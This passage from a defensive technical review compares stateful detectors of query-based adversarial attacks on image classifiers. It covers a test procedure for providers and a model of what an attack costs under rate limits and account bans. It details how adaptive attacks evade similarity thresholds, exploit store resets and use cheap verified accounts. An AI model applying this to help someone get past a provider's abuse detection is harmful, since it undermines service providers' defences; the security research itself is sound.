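The attacks in this comparison were not modified to avoid detection. Chen and colleagues also tested disguised attacks, which change each query so that it looks less like earlier ones but still gets a useful answer from the model. These tests used the same detector on CIFAR-10 and let the attacker continue after each alarm.

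| Attack | Success | Average queries | Average alarms | Queries per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, unmodified | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 | 51 |
| NES, most successful simple disguise | 55% | 13,500 | 264 | 51 |
| NES, strongest disguise | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | 138 |
| Boundary, strongest disguise | 61% | 34,200 | 240 | 143 |
| Attack guided by the attacker's own model (untargeted) | 14% | 8,192 | 82 | 100 |

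The strongest disguised attack succeeded in 76% of trials and triggered 97 alarms on average, 66 times fewer than unmodified NES. Most of this reduction came from sending 24 times fewer queries, since the number of queries per alarm rose only 2.7 times. A provider that judges a detector by the number of alarms should therefore test it against the available attacks that need the fewest queries.

An attacker would probably need more than 97 accounts per success, because that average appears to leave out the accounts lost in the 24% of trials that failed.

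When Chen and colleagues replaced the encoder with a simple comparison of pixel values, the strongest attack triggered only 12 alarms instead of 97. They had designed the disguise to create large differences between pixel values, and they expect that an attack aimed at the encoder could trigger fewer than 97.

They also repeated the tests on a model that had undergone ensemble adversarial training. The success rate of their best NES attack fell to 17%, but their best Boundary attack still succeeded 95% of the time and triggered 391 alarms. The training also made the model less accurate for ordinary customers, raising its error rate on unmodified images from 7.8% to 14.6%.

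### Adaptive attacks on Blacklight

Blacklight has to clear its store from time to time, which a patient attacker can exploit. Li and colleagues simulated attackers who stopped after each refusal and resumed once the store was empty. On CIFAR-10, the fastest attack, HopSkipJump, needed an average of 1,092 resets, or about three years if the provider clears the store daily. Boundary needed 2,285 and label-only NES 65,837.

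The three-year wait depends on how many queries the attack needs and how often the provider clears the store. HopSkipJump sent 1,125 queries over 1,092 daily resets, or about one a day. At that pace, an attack that needs only 30 queries would finish in about a month. With hourly resets, the HopSkipJump attack would take about 45 days. The wait is also per image, so an attacker could work on many images at once without waiting longer.

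Li and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew every setting except the secret salt. When the attacker's queries shared no hashes with earlier ones, the changes to the input exceeded the permitted size after 23 queries. When the attacker allowed as much overlap as the threshold permits, they exceeded it after 533. The fastest attack in their tests, ECO, needed a median of 760 queries, so Blacklight's margin was much smaller in the second case, where an attack a third shorter could have finished.

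Another test simulated attackers who could estimate the gradient perfectly and needed only a few queries. Blacklight raised an alarm in all of the attacks that averaged 6.3 queries and in 81% of those that averaged 3.1.

Their tests of simple disguises are less informative. Blacklight detected every disguised attack that succeeded, but an attack counted as detected if it raised at least one alarm. Li and colleagues had criticised Stateful Detection because a single alarm doesn't stop a persistent attacker. They didn't report whether refusing the flagged queries would have prevented the disguised attacks from succeeding.

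*Query Provenance Analysis* does report such tests, in which the detector returned its decision on each query during the attack. Li and colleagues found that attacks using simple disguises succeeded against Blacklight only 7.79% of the time, averaged over six attacks and four datasets. But on CelebA-HQ, a dataset of celebrity face photographs, a disguised Boundary attack succeeded 96% of the time and a disguised NES attack 40%. PIHA had almost the same average, 7.72%, and its worst result was 54%, also for Boundary on CelebA-HQ.

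According to the same paper, Feng, Hooda and colleagues found in 2023 that adaptive attacks defeated the leading stateful detectors. The *Query Provenance Analysis* team also tested such attacks and measured average success rates of 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA. In response, it designed a detector that examines whole sequences of queries. The team had an interest in showing that the older detectors fail, but its results agree with the earlier finding. Providers should therefore assume that the 0% attack success rates reported for Blacklight apply only to attackers who don't adapt to it.

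### A test procedure

A provider can use the following procedure to test its own detector or to judge a vendor's claims.

1. Fix the false positive rate first, using ordinary traffic and a full store. Keep the same threshold for every attack. When comparing two detectors, set both to the same false positive rate, since almost any detector can catch more attacks if it is allowed to flag more customers.

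2. Decide what counts as a success. Choose the images, the target labels and the largest permitted change in advance. Chen and colleagues note that an attacker who wants any mistake at all could simply send ordinary images to their CIFAR-10 model, which has an accuracy of 92%, and expect an error after about 13.

3. Run each attack without the defence. Label-only NES had a 0% success rate on MNIST with Blacklight, but it had succeeded only 1% of the time without it, so that result says almost nothing about the detector. The tests should include attacks that need very few queries.

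4. Give the attacker many accounts. If the provider closes accounts, report the success rate for an attacker with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 of them. If it refuses queries, let the attacker continue after each refusal and spread the queries across accounts. Include an attacker who waits for the store to clear.

5. Include an adaptive attacker who knows how the detector works but not its secret values, and who sees the same refusals and closures as a real customer would. Someone who didn't build the detector should design this attack, because developers may miss weaknesses in their own work. Repeat the test after every major change to the detector.

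6. Switch the response on and report how many attacks succeed. Give the number of queries at which the test stopped, the number of accounts used and the share of ordinary queries that the provider refused or delayed. Report the worst result for each type of image as well as the average, since an average of 7.79% can hide a case of 96%.

7. Run enough attacks to support the claim. If none of 20 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 14% (at 95% confidence). With 1,000 attacks and no successes, it could be at most about 0.3%.

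## Detecting patterns across a whole sequence of queries

Blacklight and PIHA compare each new query with the most similar earlier one, so an attacker can evade them by keeping every query just different enough from all the others. Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS), an adaptive attack that Feng, Hooda and colleagues published in 2023, automates this. It uses the provider's refusals to estimate the similarity threshold, then keeps its queries below it.

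A stricter threshold would catch some of these queries but would also flag more honest customers. The sequence as a whole gives better evidence. Suppose 1,000 queries each share 24 of their 50 hashes with an earlier query. Blacklight raises no alarm because it requires more than 25 shared hashes. But unrelated photographs rarely share as many as 24, so a thousand such matches among the same images almost certainly come from an attack or a video. Three newer detectors look for this kind of evidence, and each distinguishes attacks from videos differently.

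Attackers who don't adapt are much easier to catch. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) tests simple detectors that store only the last 50 queries. One flags a query if every pixel value is within 8/255 of its value in a stored query. Detection remained effective against the Square Attack, although that attack got slightly more queries through. The newer detectors are therefore worth their extra complexity only if they stop adaptive attackers or reduce false alarms.

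### How Query Provenance Analysis links queries

In *Query Provenance Analysis* (QPA), Li and colleagues (not the Blacklight team) connect similar queries into groups and judge each group. They start from a set of hashes $F(x)$ for each image $x$, using PIHA's hashes for colour images and Blacklight's for MNIST. The similarity of two queries is the share of hashes they have in common:

$$\text{sim}(x_i, x_j) = \frac{|F(x_i) \cap F(x_j)|}{|F(x)|}.$$

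QPA links each new query to the most similar earlier query from any account if their similarity reaches a threshold $T$. Otherwise, the query starts a new group. To set $T$, the provider loads about 1,000 ordinary images and takes the 90th percentile of the similarities between them. These images stay in the store, which makes unrelated customers' queries less likely to end up in one large group.

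The queries in an attack form a group with a regular shape. Many probes link to one image, then the attacker moves a step and the next burst of probes links to the new image. Most ordinary queries have no links (84% in one test on ImageNet).

QPA then gives each group an anomaly score, which is the sum of the similarities on its links:

$$\text{PAS}(G) = \sum_{e \in G} w_e.$$

The sum works better than the average against an adaptive attacker. Suppose OARS keeps the similarity of each link down to 0.4 over 201 queries, so the 200 links add up to a score of 80. A customer who uploads the same photograph twice creates one link with a similarity of 1, for a score of 1. An average would rank the customer as more suspicious than the attacker.

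To decide whether the highest score is unusual, QPA uses Grubbs's test, a standard test for outliers. It computes

$$G = \frac{Y_{\max} - \bar{Y}}{s},$$

where $Y_{\max}$ is the highest score, $\bar{Y}$ is the average and $s$ is the standard deviation. If 19 groups have a score of 1 and one has a score of 80, $G$ is about 4.25. The critical value for 20 groups at the 1% level is about 2.88, so the large group is an outlier. (The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round.) QPA removes the outlier and repeats the test until it finds no more.

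The final check is a graph neural network that analyses how the queries in a suspicious group connect. It runs only on groups of more than 15 queries, because smaller groups have too little structure. Li and colleagues trained it separately for each dataset, on ordinary queries and five recorded runs of each attack. Without this network, QPA flagged 5.29% of ordinary queries on average in tests with HopSkipJump. The provider refuses queries that QPA assigns to an attack group.

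### Results for Query Provenance Analysis

Li and colleagues tested QPA against six attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CelebA-HQ. Attack queries made up 1% of the traffic. The table shows query coverage on two of the datasets.

| Attack | Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | QPA, CIFAR-10 | Blacklight, ImageNet | QPA, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 97% | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Square | 99% | 100% | 98% | 99% |
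| HopSkipJump | 95% | 89% | 95% | 98% |
| QEBA | 95% | 76% | 94% | 97% |
| Boundary | 21% | 94% | 3% | 99% |
| SurFree | 7% | 81% | 5% | 99% |

Most of the improvement is for Boundary and SurFree. Blacklight's developers reported 95% coverage for Boundary on ImageNet, compared with 3% here. Their targeted attacks took tens of thousands of queries, while Li and colleagues' untargeted ones averaged 6,468. This probably explains much of the gap, because Blacklight catches Boundary mainly in its late stages.

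On CIFAR-10, QPA flagged fewer HopSkipJump and QEBA queries than Blacklight did, and its false positive rate was often higher (0.03% to 0.18%, compared with 0.03% to 0.09%). Across all four datasets, QPA's false positive rate averaged 0.04% and Blacklight's 0.77%, but most of that difference comes from a single test in which Blacklight flagged 13% of ordinary MNIST images.

QPA's clearest gain on ordinary traffic is for video. On the YouTube Faces clips, it flagged 0.23% of frames, less than a hundredth of the rate for Blacklight or PIHA. A fixed camera that sends the same scene all day could produce much larger groups of similar frames than these clips do, so a provider with such customers would need to test that case separately.

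QPA also resisted OARS, which succeeded in about 4% of attacks on average, roughly a twentieth of its success rate against Blacklight or PIHA. On ImageNet, none of the 600 attacks succeeded. QPA's worst results were on CIFAR-10, where the OARS versions of Square and QEBA succeeded 20% and 18% of the time. According to Li and colleagues, these attacks can fool the model within ten queries on some images, before QPA has enough queries to detect the attack.

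One recorded attack illustrates the advantage of scoring the whole group. An OARS version of NES succeeded against Blacklight after 3,075 queries, 97.4% of which Blacklight failed to flag. Against QPA, the attack stopped after 614 queries because it could find no further step that QPA would let through. The group's score had kept rising even though no single similarity had crossed the alarm threshold.

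QPA reacts more slowly than the older detectors. Its first alarm came after 20 queries on average, compared with about five for Blacklight and PIHA. Against SurFree on CIFAR-10, QPA took 45 queries to raise an alarm, more than a quarter of the 167 that the attack needed.

This delay also matters for an attacker who waits for the daily reset of QPA's store. Li and colleagues divide an average attack of 6,721 queries by 20 queries a day and estimate that such an attack would take 333 days. The same calculation for SurFree on CIFAR-10 gives about four days. A provider should therefore calculate the wait for the shortest attack it is worried about.

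They also ran four attacks at once, some aimed at one image and some at different images. This is a useful test because several large groups raise both the average score and the standard deviation, so each group stands out less. QPA still flagged 94% to 97% of the attack queries, with a false positive rate of 0.06% to 0.07%.

QPA took about 15 milliseconds per ImageNet query on a 128-core server and was 3 to 11 times faster than Blacklight across the four datasets. It is fast partly because it keeps only the 20 highest-scoring groups in memory and moves the rest to disk. On a large service, 20 customers sending video could fill those places and push a new attack's group out of memory before its score had grown. The provider could keep more groups in memory, but checks would be slower.

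### Delta Similarity compares the changes between queries

Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, ignore how similar the images are and compare the changes from one query to the next. For three consecutive queries $x_{i-2}$, $x_{i-1}$ and $x_i$, the changes are

$$\delta_{i-1} = x_{i-1} - x_{i-2}, \qquad \delta_i = x_i - x_{i-1}.$$

Delta Similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

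$$DS = \frac{\delta_{i-1} \cdot \delta_i}{\|\delta_{i-1}\|_2\,\|\delta_i\|_2}.$$

It is 1 if both changes go in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they go in opposite directions.

Take a tiny image with three pixel values, (5, 3, 8). An attacker probes around it by raising a different value by 1 in each query:

- Query 1 is (6, 3, 8).
- Query 2 is (5, 4, 8), a change of (−1, 1, 0).
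- Query 3 is (5, 3, 9), a change of (0, −1, 1).

Multiplying the two changes value by value and adding up gives $0 - 1 + 0 = -1$. Each change has length $\sqrt{2}$, so

$$DS = \frac{-1}{\sqrt{2} \times \sqrt{2}} = -0.5.$$

The original image cancels out of the calculation, so the result is −0.5 for any image. The size of the probes doesn't affect the result either, as long as they are all equally large.

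Real attacks use random probes, but the result is nearly the same because, in an image with thousands of pixel values, random probes are almost at right angles to each other and almost equal in length. Such probes make up 96% of HopSkipJump's queries, so most of its values are close to −0.5. NES sends its probes in opposite pairs, first adding a random change to the image and then subtracting it, which gives −0.707.

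A value of −0.5 alone does not prove an attack, because three unrelated photographs also give about −0.5 on average, for a similar reason. However, the values from an attack's random probes cluster tightly around one number, while those from ordinary CIFAR-10 images varied much more, with an average of −0.494 and a standard deviation of about 0.39.

The detector, which Park and colleagues call Gradient Watch Adversarial Detection (GWAD), therefore looks at many values together. It sorts the last 256 values into a histogram, and a small neural network classifies the histogram as ordinary traffic or one of six attacks. They trained this network on attacks against only ten images and used artificial random numbers in place of ordinary traffic, so a provider could train it without storing any customer's photographs.

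### Results for Delta Similarity

GWAD was trained on six attacks against CIFAR-10 (HopSkipJump, NES, Boundary, SimBA, Sign-Opt and Sign-Flip) and detected at least 99.4% of their queries on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It also detected every query from QEBA and SurFree on CIFAR-10, although neither attack was in its training data.

These tests give little evidence of how early GWAD raises an alarm. Park and colleagues let the attacks run until the query budget ran out and checked GWAD at random points, so most checks came after attack queries had filled the histogram, which takes 258 queries. When they shortened the histogram to 16 queries, GWAD still detected 100% of HopSkipJump and 99.4% of Sign-Flip, but they reported no false positive rates for the shorter version.

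They did measure false positives for the standard version on several kinds of ordinary traffic.

| Ordinary traffic | Blacklight | PIHA | GWAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled ImageNet photographs | 0.16% | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| Street scenes from a moving car | 2.17% | 1.43% | 0% |
| Infrared images from aircraft at night | 16.92% | Not applicable | 1.29% |
| Heads from consecutive film frames | 25.47% | 26.19% | 17.99% |

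GWAD had the fewest false alarms in every test, but it still flagged 18% of the film frames. This is probably because each frame of a nearly still scene is the same picture plus a little fresh noise, which has the same mathematical form as an attacker's random probes. GWAD therefore suits a customer with a moving camera much better than one with a fixed camera.

The OARS versions of NES, HopSkipJump and QEBA never succeeded against GWAD, and the OARS version of Square succeeded 5% of the time. But OARS was designed to make queries less similar to each other, and GWAD's Delta Similarity doesn't measure how similar queries are. This test is therefore easier for GWAD than one in which the attacker tries to evade Delta Similarity.

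Park and colleagues also ran such a test, mixing ordinary images in with the attack queries. Detection stayed perfect with up to 1.5 ordinary images per attack query, fell to about 80% with two and was almost zero with ten. However, the attacker has to send more queries. For example, Sign-Opt needed an average of 2,221 queries without ordinary images and 7,095 with 2.5 of them per attack query.

This weakness matters even if the attacker does nothing to exploit it, because a service with many customers receives their queries mixed together. If 1% of all queries belong to an attack, 99 ordinary images arrive for each attack query. GWAD can't work on that stream unless something first separates the attack queries from the rest.

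GWAD+, an extended version of GWAD, screens the queries first. It reduces each image to a 32 × 32 outline of its edges, compares it with the last 100 queries, and passes it to GWAD only if it resembles one of them. When ten ordinary images were sent for each attack query, GWAD+ detected at least 99.2% of the attack queries.

However, the screener brings back a similarity threshold, and Park and colleagues report no test of OARS against it. The screener's memory is also so short that a single customer sending 30 images a second would fill it in just over three seconds, pushing out slower customers' queries. They found little change in detection when they raised the memory to 1,000 queries, but at the same rate that would still cover only about 33 seconds.

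### Following the model's confidence scores

Lee and colleagues use the model's answers to distinguish attacks from video. Their detector groups similar queries, then checks whether each group's confidence scores follow a pattern over time. An attacker chooses each query partly based on earlier answers, so the scores tend to drift as the attack progresses. The researchers expect the scores for similar but harmless images to vary at random.

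The first phase uses hashes of small pieces of the image, as Blacklight does, but rounds pixel values more coarsely. On ImageNet, a query counts as similar if more than 7 of its 75 pieces match earlier ones, a much looser rule than Blacklight's 26 of 50 hashes. This catches more attack queries but also more harmless ones. Once a group has 15 queries, it goes to the second phase, which is meant to clear the harmless ones.

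The second phase takes the label that the model gave the first query in the group, such as "cat", and follows the score for "cat" through the rest. It then applies the Ljung–Box test, which measures whether each score depends on earlier ones:

$$Q = n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h} \frac{\hat{\rho}_k^2}{n-k}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of scores, $\hat{\rho}_k$ is the correlation between scores $k$ queries apart, and $h$ is the largest gap considered. Suppose the score for "cat" falls by the same amount in each of 15 queries. The correlation between neighbouring scores is 0.8, so with $h = 1$, $Q \approx 11.7$. Independent scores would produce a value this high in fewer than one in a thousand groups. If the correlation were only 0.2, $Q$ would be about 0.7, which independent scores would exceed about 40% of the time.

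Lee and colleagues raise an alarm if the probability of getting such a high $Q$ by chance is below 2.5%. They chose this limit using the Square Attack. The test caught every attack sequence of 15 queries and flagged 2% of ordinary sequences, close to the 2.5% expected by design. If the provider retests a group each time it grows, a camera that runs all day has many chances to trigger a false alarm.

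For the main test, they hid the first 50 queries of each of five attacks (Boundary, HopSkipJump, a HopSkipJump variant designed to evade Blacklight, Square and SimBA) among ordinary photographs and camera stills. The detector found all the attack queries on CIFAR-10 and at least 98% on ImageNet. By the paper's definition, none of its alarms were wrong on CIFAR-10 and about 6% were on ImageNet.

The camera stills in this test were in random order, which removes any gradual change found in real video. If a car drives slowly into view, the score for "car" rises from frame to frame, much as it might during an attack. The detector raised no false alarms in the test with successive camera stills, which is better evidence because the stills were in their real order. But those sequences were short, so the test doesn't cover long recordings or repeated checks.

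On average, the detector needed 20 queries to identify an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, out of the 50 recorded for each attack. Detection after 45 queries is too late to stop a Square Attack that needs only about 30.

Checking about 30,000 ImageNet queries took 2.5 minutes, or 5 milliseconds each, without a graphics card. The stored image pieces and scores used at most about 25 MB. The detector saves memory by limiting the number and length of its groups and dropping those that have gone longest without a new query. Dropping groups this way could help a slow attacker on a busy service.

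Lee and colleagues tested OARS only against the first phase. With 20 images per dataset, neither the HopSkipJump nor the Boundary version of OARS succeeded within 50,000 queries. OARS needed roughly twice as much noise to get past this phase as to get past Blacklight, and the extra noise made its queries less useful for finding an adversarial example. Lee and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the second phase and tries to hide the drift in the scores.

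### A weakness in approximate similarity search

Comparing short summaries instead of whole images works only if similar images have similar summaries. Lee and colleagues describe how an attacker can exploit the exceptions. Let $D$ be the distance that the designer would like to measure and $\tilde{D}$ the fast approximation. The attacker looks for two images $x$ and $x'$ with

$$D(x, x') \le \varepsilon \quad \text{but} \quad \tilde{D}(x, x') \ge \delta,$$

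where $\varepsilon$ is small and $\delta$ is large. The images are close, but the detector treats them as unrelated.

An attack of this kind against Blacklight, combined with Boundary, produced an adversarial example with little visible change, even though Blacklight used its recommended settings and a secret salt. It also probed the detector far less than OARS does. One variant worked about 65% of the time, but no success rate is reported for the full attack over a large set of images.

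The salt didn't prevent this because it hides the hash values, while the attack exploits how Blacklight reduces an image before hashing it. Lee and colleagues propose making that reduction partly random and keeping the randomness secret. Comparing more pieces of each image also helps because it approximates the intended distance more closely, but it slows every check.

QPA could have the same problem, because it relies on hashes to link queries. If an attack keeps the similarities below $T$, QPA forms no group and has no score to add up. Li and colleagues acknowledge that QPA depends on a good summary and advise providers to choose one that suits their images.

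A better summary might also make the older approach of comparing individual queries more robust. *AdvQDet* (2024) adapts CLIP, a public network that turns images into lists of numbers, for this purpose. The paper reports that the adapted network detected OARS versions of six attacks within three queries on average and reduced their success rate to 0%. That is much faster than QPA's 20 queries. A provider would still have to check how often the network flags video and edited photographs, as with any summary that treats altered copies as the same picture.

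### Independent tests and conflicting results

Each team tested its own detector, and no one appears to have published an independent replication of any of the three. Li and colleagues have released their code, as have Park and colleagues, so others could run those two detectors. All three teams used Blacklight as a baseline, and two also used PIHA, but none compared its detector with either of the others.

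The table shows how often OARS attacks succeeded against Blacklight on CIFAR-10 in each team's tests. This shared baseline gives a rough check on the experiments.

| OARS version | Li and colleagues | Park and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99% | 98% | Not tested |
| QEBA | 98% | 98% | Not tested |
| Square | 93% | 96% | Not tested |
| HopSkipJump | 82% | 75% | 0% |
| Boundary | 98% | Not tested | 0% |

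The first two teams' results agree closely, which makes it more likely that they ran OARS correctly. Lee and colleagues' results are too different to be due to chance, even with only 20 images, so their team probably used other settings or a stricter limit on the final change. Their CIFAR-10 test can't show that their detector resists OARS better than Blacklight does, since no attack succeeded against either. On ImageNet, OARS succeeded against Blacklight in 35% of HopSkipJump attacks and 55% of Boundary attacks, so the 0% against the first phase of their own detector is stronger evidence.

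There is still little evidence on how well any of the three detectors works against adaptive attackers. Blacklight also looked very strong until an outside team designed an attack against it. OARS targets similarity thresholds, and an attacker who studied group scores, histograms or confidence scores might do better.

### What a provider needs to run these detectors

| Detector | What it needs | When that is hard to get |
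|---|---|---|
| QPA | Summaries of queries from all accounts, and recorded attacks on similar images for training | The provider has to keep customers' data separate, or its images differ from public datasets |
| GWAD | Consecutive queries in order, with little unrelated traffic between them | The attacker uses many accounts, or requests arrive at several servers |
| Lee and colleagues' detector | Confidence scores, and the order of queries within each group | An outside security company sees only the images or final labels |

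A provider can use Lee and colleagues' method without showing confidence scores to its customers. A classifier normally computes these scores before it picks a label, so a provider that returns only labels can still save the scores for its detector. This takes more work if the detector runs on a separate system in front of the model.

Linking accounts is mainly a problem for GWAD. QPA and the detector by Lee and colleagues both group queries by content, so they can connect Sybil accounts that work on the same image. GWAD could run separately on each account, but an attacker with 100 accounts might then send only a few dozen queries from each, too few to fill a histogram. Running GWAD+ on the combined traffic avoids this shortage but depends on the screener.

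A detector that classifies each query on its own does not need to link queries to one another. *FlowGuard* (2026) proposes one to detect attempts to copy a network intrusion detector, and tests it with queries spread over 100 identities. This approach suits attacks whose individual queries look unusual, but is less promising against adversarial examples, because a single query can be an ordinary photograph with a barely visible change.

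The provider also has to decide how to order queries, because parallel requests can reach the servers in a different order from the one in which the customer sent them, and the images in a 16-image request have no order in time. It could number images by their position in the request and record when each request arrived. It should then test the detector on traffic that went through its real servers, since the published tests fed images to the detectors in order.

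## Calculating what an attack costs under limits and detection

Queries take an attacker time and money. A provider can estimate both from a few numbers to judge whether a planned defence would deter anyone.

### The cost model

Write $Q$ for the number of queries an attack sends, $r$ for the rate that the provider allows each account, and $A$ for the number of accounts the attacker uses at the same time. Each query costs $p$. The attacker uses up $K$ accounts in total, and each one costs $a$ to open. The time $T$ and the money $M$ are then

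$$T = \frac{Q}{r\,A}, \qquad M = Q\,p + K\,a.$$

Suppose an attack sends 10,000 queries from two accounts at a time, each limited to 100 queries a minute. The attack takes 50 minutes. At a tenth of a cent each, the queries cost $10. If the attacker loses five accounts that cost $2 each, that adds another $10.

| What the provider does | Effect on the attacker |
|---|---|
| Lowers the rate limit | Lowers $r$, so the attack takes longer |
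| Raises its prices | Raises $p$ |
| Refuses flagged queries | Raises $Q$, because fewer queries get an answer |
| Closes accounts after alarms | Raises $K$ |
| Checks identity or requires a payment card | Raises $a$, and usually lowers $A$ |

Both formulas give minimum values. An attacker has to wait for answers before choosing the next step, so may send queries more slowly than the rate limit allows. The attacker's labour and computers also add to the cost.

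### A rate limit on its own

The median HopSkipJump attack on ImageNet took 12,625 queries in tests by Li and colleagues. Sending that many takes about seven minutes at Google Cloud's default limit of 1,800 images a minute. In September 2025, Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* listed label detection at $1.50 per 1,000 images, the same price Chen and colleagues used in 2019, so the attack would cost about $19.

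The table gives the same calculation for other attacks on ImageNet models, ignoring free queries.

| Attack | Median queries | Time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square (any wrong label) | 31 | 1 second | $0.05 |
| ECO | 3,066 | 1.7 minutes | $4.60 |
| HopSkipJump | 12,625 | 7 minutes | $19 |
| Boundary | 69,509 | 39 minutes | $104 |

A thousand HopSkipJump attacks would take 12.6 million queries and 4.9 days. At a flat $1.50 per 1,000, the queries would cost about $18,900, but Google Cloud charges nothing for the first 1,000 images each month and $1.00 per 1,000 above five million. If all the queries fell in one month, the bill would be about $15,100. For explicit-content detection bought on its own, the price above five million is $0.60 per 1,000, and the total would be about $12,100. Google Cloud's *Vision AI*, a product page from October 2026, still lists the free images and the discount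 above five million.

These totals are probably too low, because they use median rather than average query counts.

With ten accounts, the thousand attacks would take about 12 hours. The rate limit doesn't affect the bill, although the attacker might lose the volume discount by splitting the queries.

A provider would have to limit each account to about 1,800 images a day to make the median HopSkipJump attack take a week. Many honest customers need more than that, and a Square Attack of 31 queries would still finish within half an hour. Doubling the price would be no better targeted, because it would add $19 to the cost of the HopSkipJump attack and about $150 a month to the bill of a customer who labels 100,000 images a month.

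### Free queries

Microsoft limits the free tier of Azure Vision to 20 transactions a minute, and at that rate the median HopSkipJump attack would take 10.5 hours. A monthly cap slows an attack much more. If the free tier also stopped at 5,000 transactions a month, the attack would run into a third calendar month, though an attacker who started on 31 January could finish on 1 March, little more than four weeks later.

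Using only Google Cloud's free allowance of 1,000 images a month, the same attack would run into a thirteenth month on one account. An attacker with 13 accounts could finish it in one month without paying for any queries. Free queries therefore make extra accounts more attractive, because each account reduces the bill as well as speeding up the attack.

Introductory credits can have a larger effect. Google Cloud offers new customers up to $300 to try Vision AI and its other products. If a customer could spend the full $300 on label detection, it would pay for 200,000 images, enough for 15 HopSkipJump attacks of median length. A provider should check a customer's identity before granting such a credit, because otherwise a new account may be worth more to an attacker than it costs to create.

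### The price of avoiding every alarm

Chen and colleagues estimated what their detector, Stateful Detection, would cost an attacker who wanted to keep a single account and never trigger an alarm. They started from their most successful disguised attack, which triggered 97 alarms on average. To avoid an alarm, this attacker has to wait until the detector deletes the earlier queries, so the cost depends on the detector's rule for deleting queries.

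If it keeps each query for 100 hours, the attacker has to wait 100 hours for each alarm avoided:

$$97 \times 100 \text{ hours} = 9{,}700 \text{ hours} \approx 404 \text{ days}.$$

If the detector instead keeps the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can push out the old ones by sending 10,000 unrelated images. Avoiding 97 alarms this way takes 970,000 extra queries. With the attack's own 13,400 queries, the total cost is about $1,475 (Chen and colleagues give about $1,500). Without the detector, the attack would cost about $20.

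The 10,000-query history makes the attack about 70 times more expensive but barely delays it, since 983,400 queries take only nine hours at 1,800 a minute. The 100-hour history delays the attack by more than a year but leaves the price at $20. A provider can get both the higher price and the longer delay by keeping each query until it is more than 100 hours old and at least 10,000 newer ones have arrived.

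A longer history of 100,000 queries would take up only about 51 MB and would raise the attacker's bill to about $12,200, even with Google Cloud's volume discount. It would also cause more false alarms unless the provider tightened the threshold.

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The attacker knows exactly which queries would trigger an alarm. A real attacker wouldn't, because the encoder is secret, so this makes the attack look cheaper than it is.
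- The attack succeeds. In the tests it succeeded only 76% of the time. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the average cost per success is about $1,940 rather than $1,475.
- The attack never improves. One that triggered 10 alarms would need a wait of 42 days, or about $150 in extra queries.
- The attacker has only one account.

The last assumption matters most, because ten accounts taking turns would cut the wait from 404 days to about 38, and 98 accounts would remove it. Extra accounts would not help against a detector that checks queries from all accounts against one store, such as Blacklight.

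Label detection cost the same in 2025 as in 2019, so recalculating the price estimate for 2025 changes it only by $1.50, the value of the free images.

### What an account costs

An attacker could also ignore the alarms and replace each account the provider closes. The attack then requires 97 accounts and $20 for queries.

When the detector keeps a history of 10,000 queries, avoiding one alarm takes 10,000 queries, which cost $15. An attacker who can get an account for less than $15 therefore saves money by triggering the alarm and losing the account.

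| Cost of one account | Cost of the attack if the provider closes 97 accounts | Cheaper choice for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $30 | Lose the accounts |
| $1 | $117 | Lose the accounts |
| $5 | $505 | Lose the accounts |
| $15 | $1,475 | Equal |
| $50 | $4,870 | Avoid the alarms, for $1,475 |

Making accounts cost more than $15 raises the cost of the attack further only if the provider also keeps a longer query history. Free queries lower the attacker's cost here too. Each of the 97 accounts would send only about 138 queries before the provider closed it, which is within a free allowance of 1,000. At $0.10 an account, the attack would cost less than $10, about half what it would cost from one paid account with no detector.

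Many websites text new users a code to check that they have a phone number, and there is a market for passing this check. The price is part of the cost of a fake account. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a study by University of Cambridge researchers published in *Science*, introduced an index that tracks this price daily for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

The price of a verification varies widely by country. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives averages for the year to July 2025 of $0.10 for a British number, $0.26 for an American one, $3.24 for an Australian one and $4.93 for a Japanese one. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. At these averages, 97 verifications would cost about $10 with British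 numbers and $478 with Japanese ones.

The average price of a verification ranged from $0.08 for Meta to $1.02 for WhatsApp. An attacker who needs a few hundred accounts is unlikely to run short, because sellers kept millions of verifications available for Britain and the United States.

The listed price can understate the cost of a working account, because many verifications fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large supplier and over 90% with another. At 21%, an attacker who paid for every attempt would spend nearly five times the listed price per working account. Much of the difference was due to the type of phone number. Many platforms can recognise and refuse virtual numbers, whereas a number on a physical SIM card looks like an ordinary customer's. A provider can therefore raise $a$ by refusing virtual numbers,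 though this inconveniences customers who use them honestly.

These prices are a lower bound for a cloud account that also needs a means of payment. Customers need a billing account even to use the 1,000 free images, according to an anonymous reply in *Google Vision API pricing* (2022), a thread on Google's developer forum. The Cambridge index doesn't include the added cost of meeting this requirement. An attacker who breaks into another customer's account avoids the sign-up checks and leaves that customer with the bill, so a provider also needs to protect existing accounts.

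### When some queries cost more than others

In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) argue that the total number of queries is a misleading measure of an attack's cost. They consider platforms that use a model to filter uploads, such as a social network that bans nudity. A user can upload thousands of harmless photographs to such a platform without trouble but may lose their account after a handful of forbidden ones. The paper calls a query "flagged" if the filter classifies it as forbidden, whether or not it resembles an earlier query.

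They therefore give flagged queries a separate price:

$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}},$$

where $c_0$ is the basic cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the extra cost of a flagged one. This fits the cost model above. If a platform closes an account after $v$ violations, the attacker uses up $K = Q_{\text{flagged}}/v$ accounts, so each flagged query costs $a/v$.

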